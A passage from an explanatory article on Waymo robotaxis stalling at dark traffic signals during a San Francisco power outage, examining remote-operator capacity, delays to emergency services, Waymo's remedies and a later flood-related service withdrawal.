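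According to Waymo's blog post, the cars "may occasionally" ask. At a hearing in March, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, as reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). If most of them happened at dark signals, that is about one long stop for every four or five signals crossed. *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED, 2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably a count of stoppages, because Waymo's filing puts only 829 cars in the affected area during the peak hours.

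KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. A rough calculation shows how 70 can be plenty on a normal day but far too few in a power cut. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 operators can answer 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 3,000 cars that each asked once an hour would make only 50 requests a minute. In a power cut, suppose all 70 operators work on San Francisco, where 829 cars each need help after every 2 minutes of driving. Each car could then get an answer only once every 5.9 minutes and would stand still for 3.9 of them.

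Those figures for demand and answering time are invented, but they illustrate the same kind of common-mode failure that defeats redundant sensors. Staffing for remote help relies on cars needing it at different times, and the power cut made many need it at once. The power cut could also have disrupted the cars' connection to the operators, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

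Stopping was a safe state for the passengers, but it obstructed emergency services. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The Waymo hotline that first responders used to get cars cleared was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law that KQED cites requires an answer within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m., 14 minutes after the mayor texted its chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

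Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue in *Assured Autonomy* (2025) that an autonomous system should get more freedom only if each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a clearly assigned person to escalate to. Waymo's cars had a signal, a planned action and people to ask, but not enough people for a day when hundreds of cars needed them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for such failures (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). At the hearing, Waymo would not disclose its ratio of operators to cars or say when its capacity would increase.

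Waymo's main technical remedy is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". In effect, this raises the threshold for requesting human confirmation. It should shorten the queue, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that many of the requests were unnecessary, though Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings a human had confirmed first. But if a car misjudges a dark junction, a human is now less likely to check its decision. More operators wouldn't necessarily clear a jam either. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which operators free them matters, and a system that treats each car separately may not find the right one.

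Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that in November 2026 several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service. Five days later, ahead of further storms, Waymo withdrew all its cars in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no date for their return, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. A weather forecast can trigger a withdrawal hours ahead, compared with seconds for a camera, and a car that is already at the depot doesn't need a remote operator. The drawback is that the whole city loses service, including on streets that stay dry.
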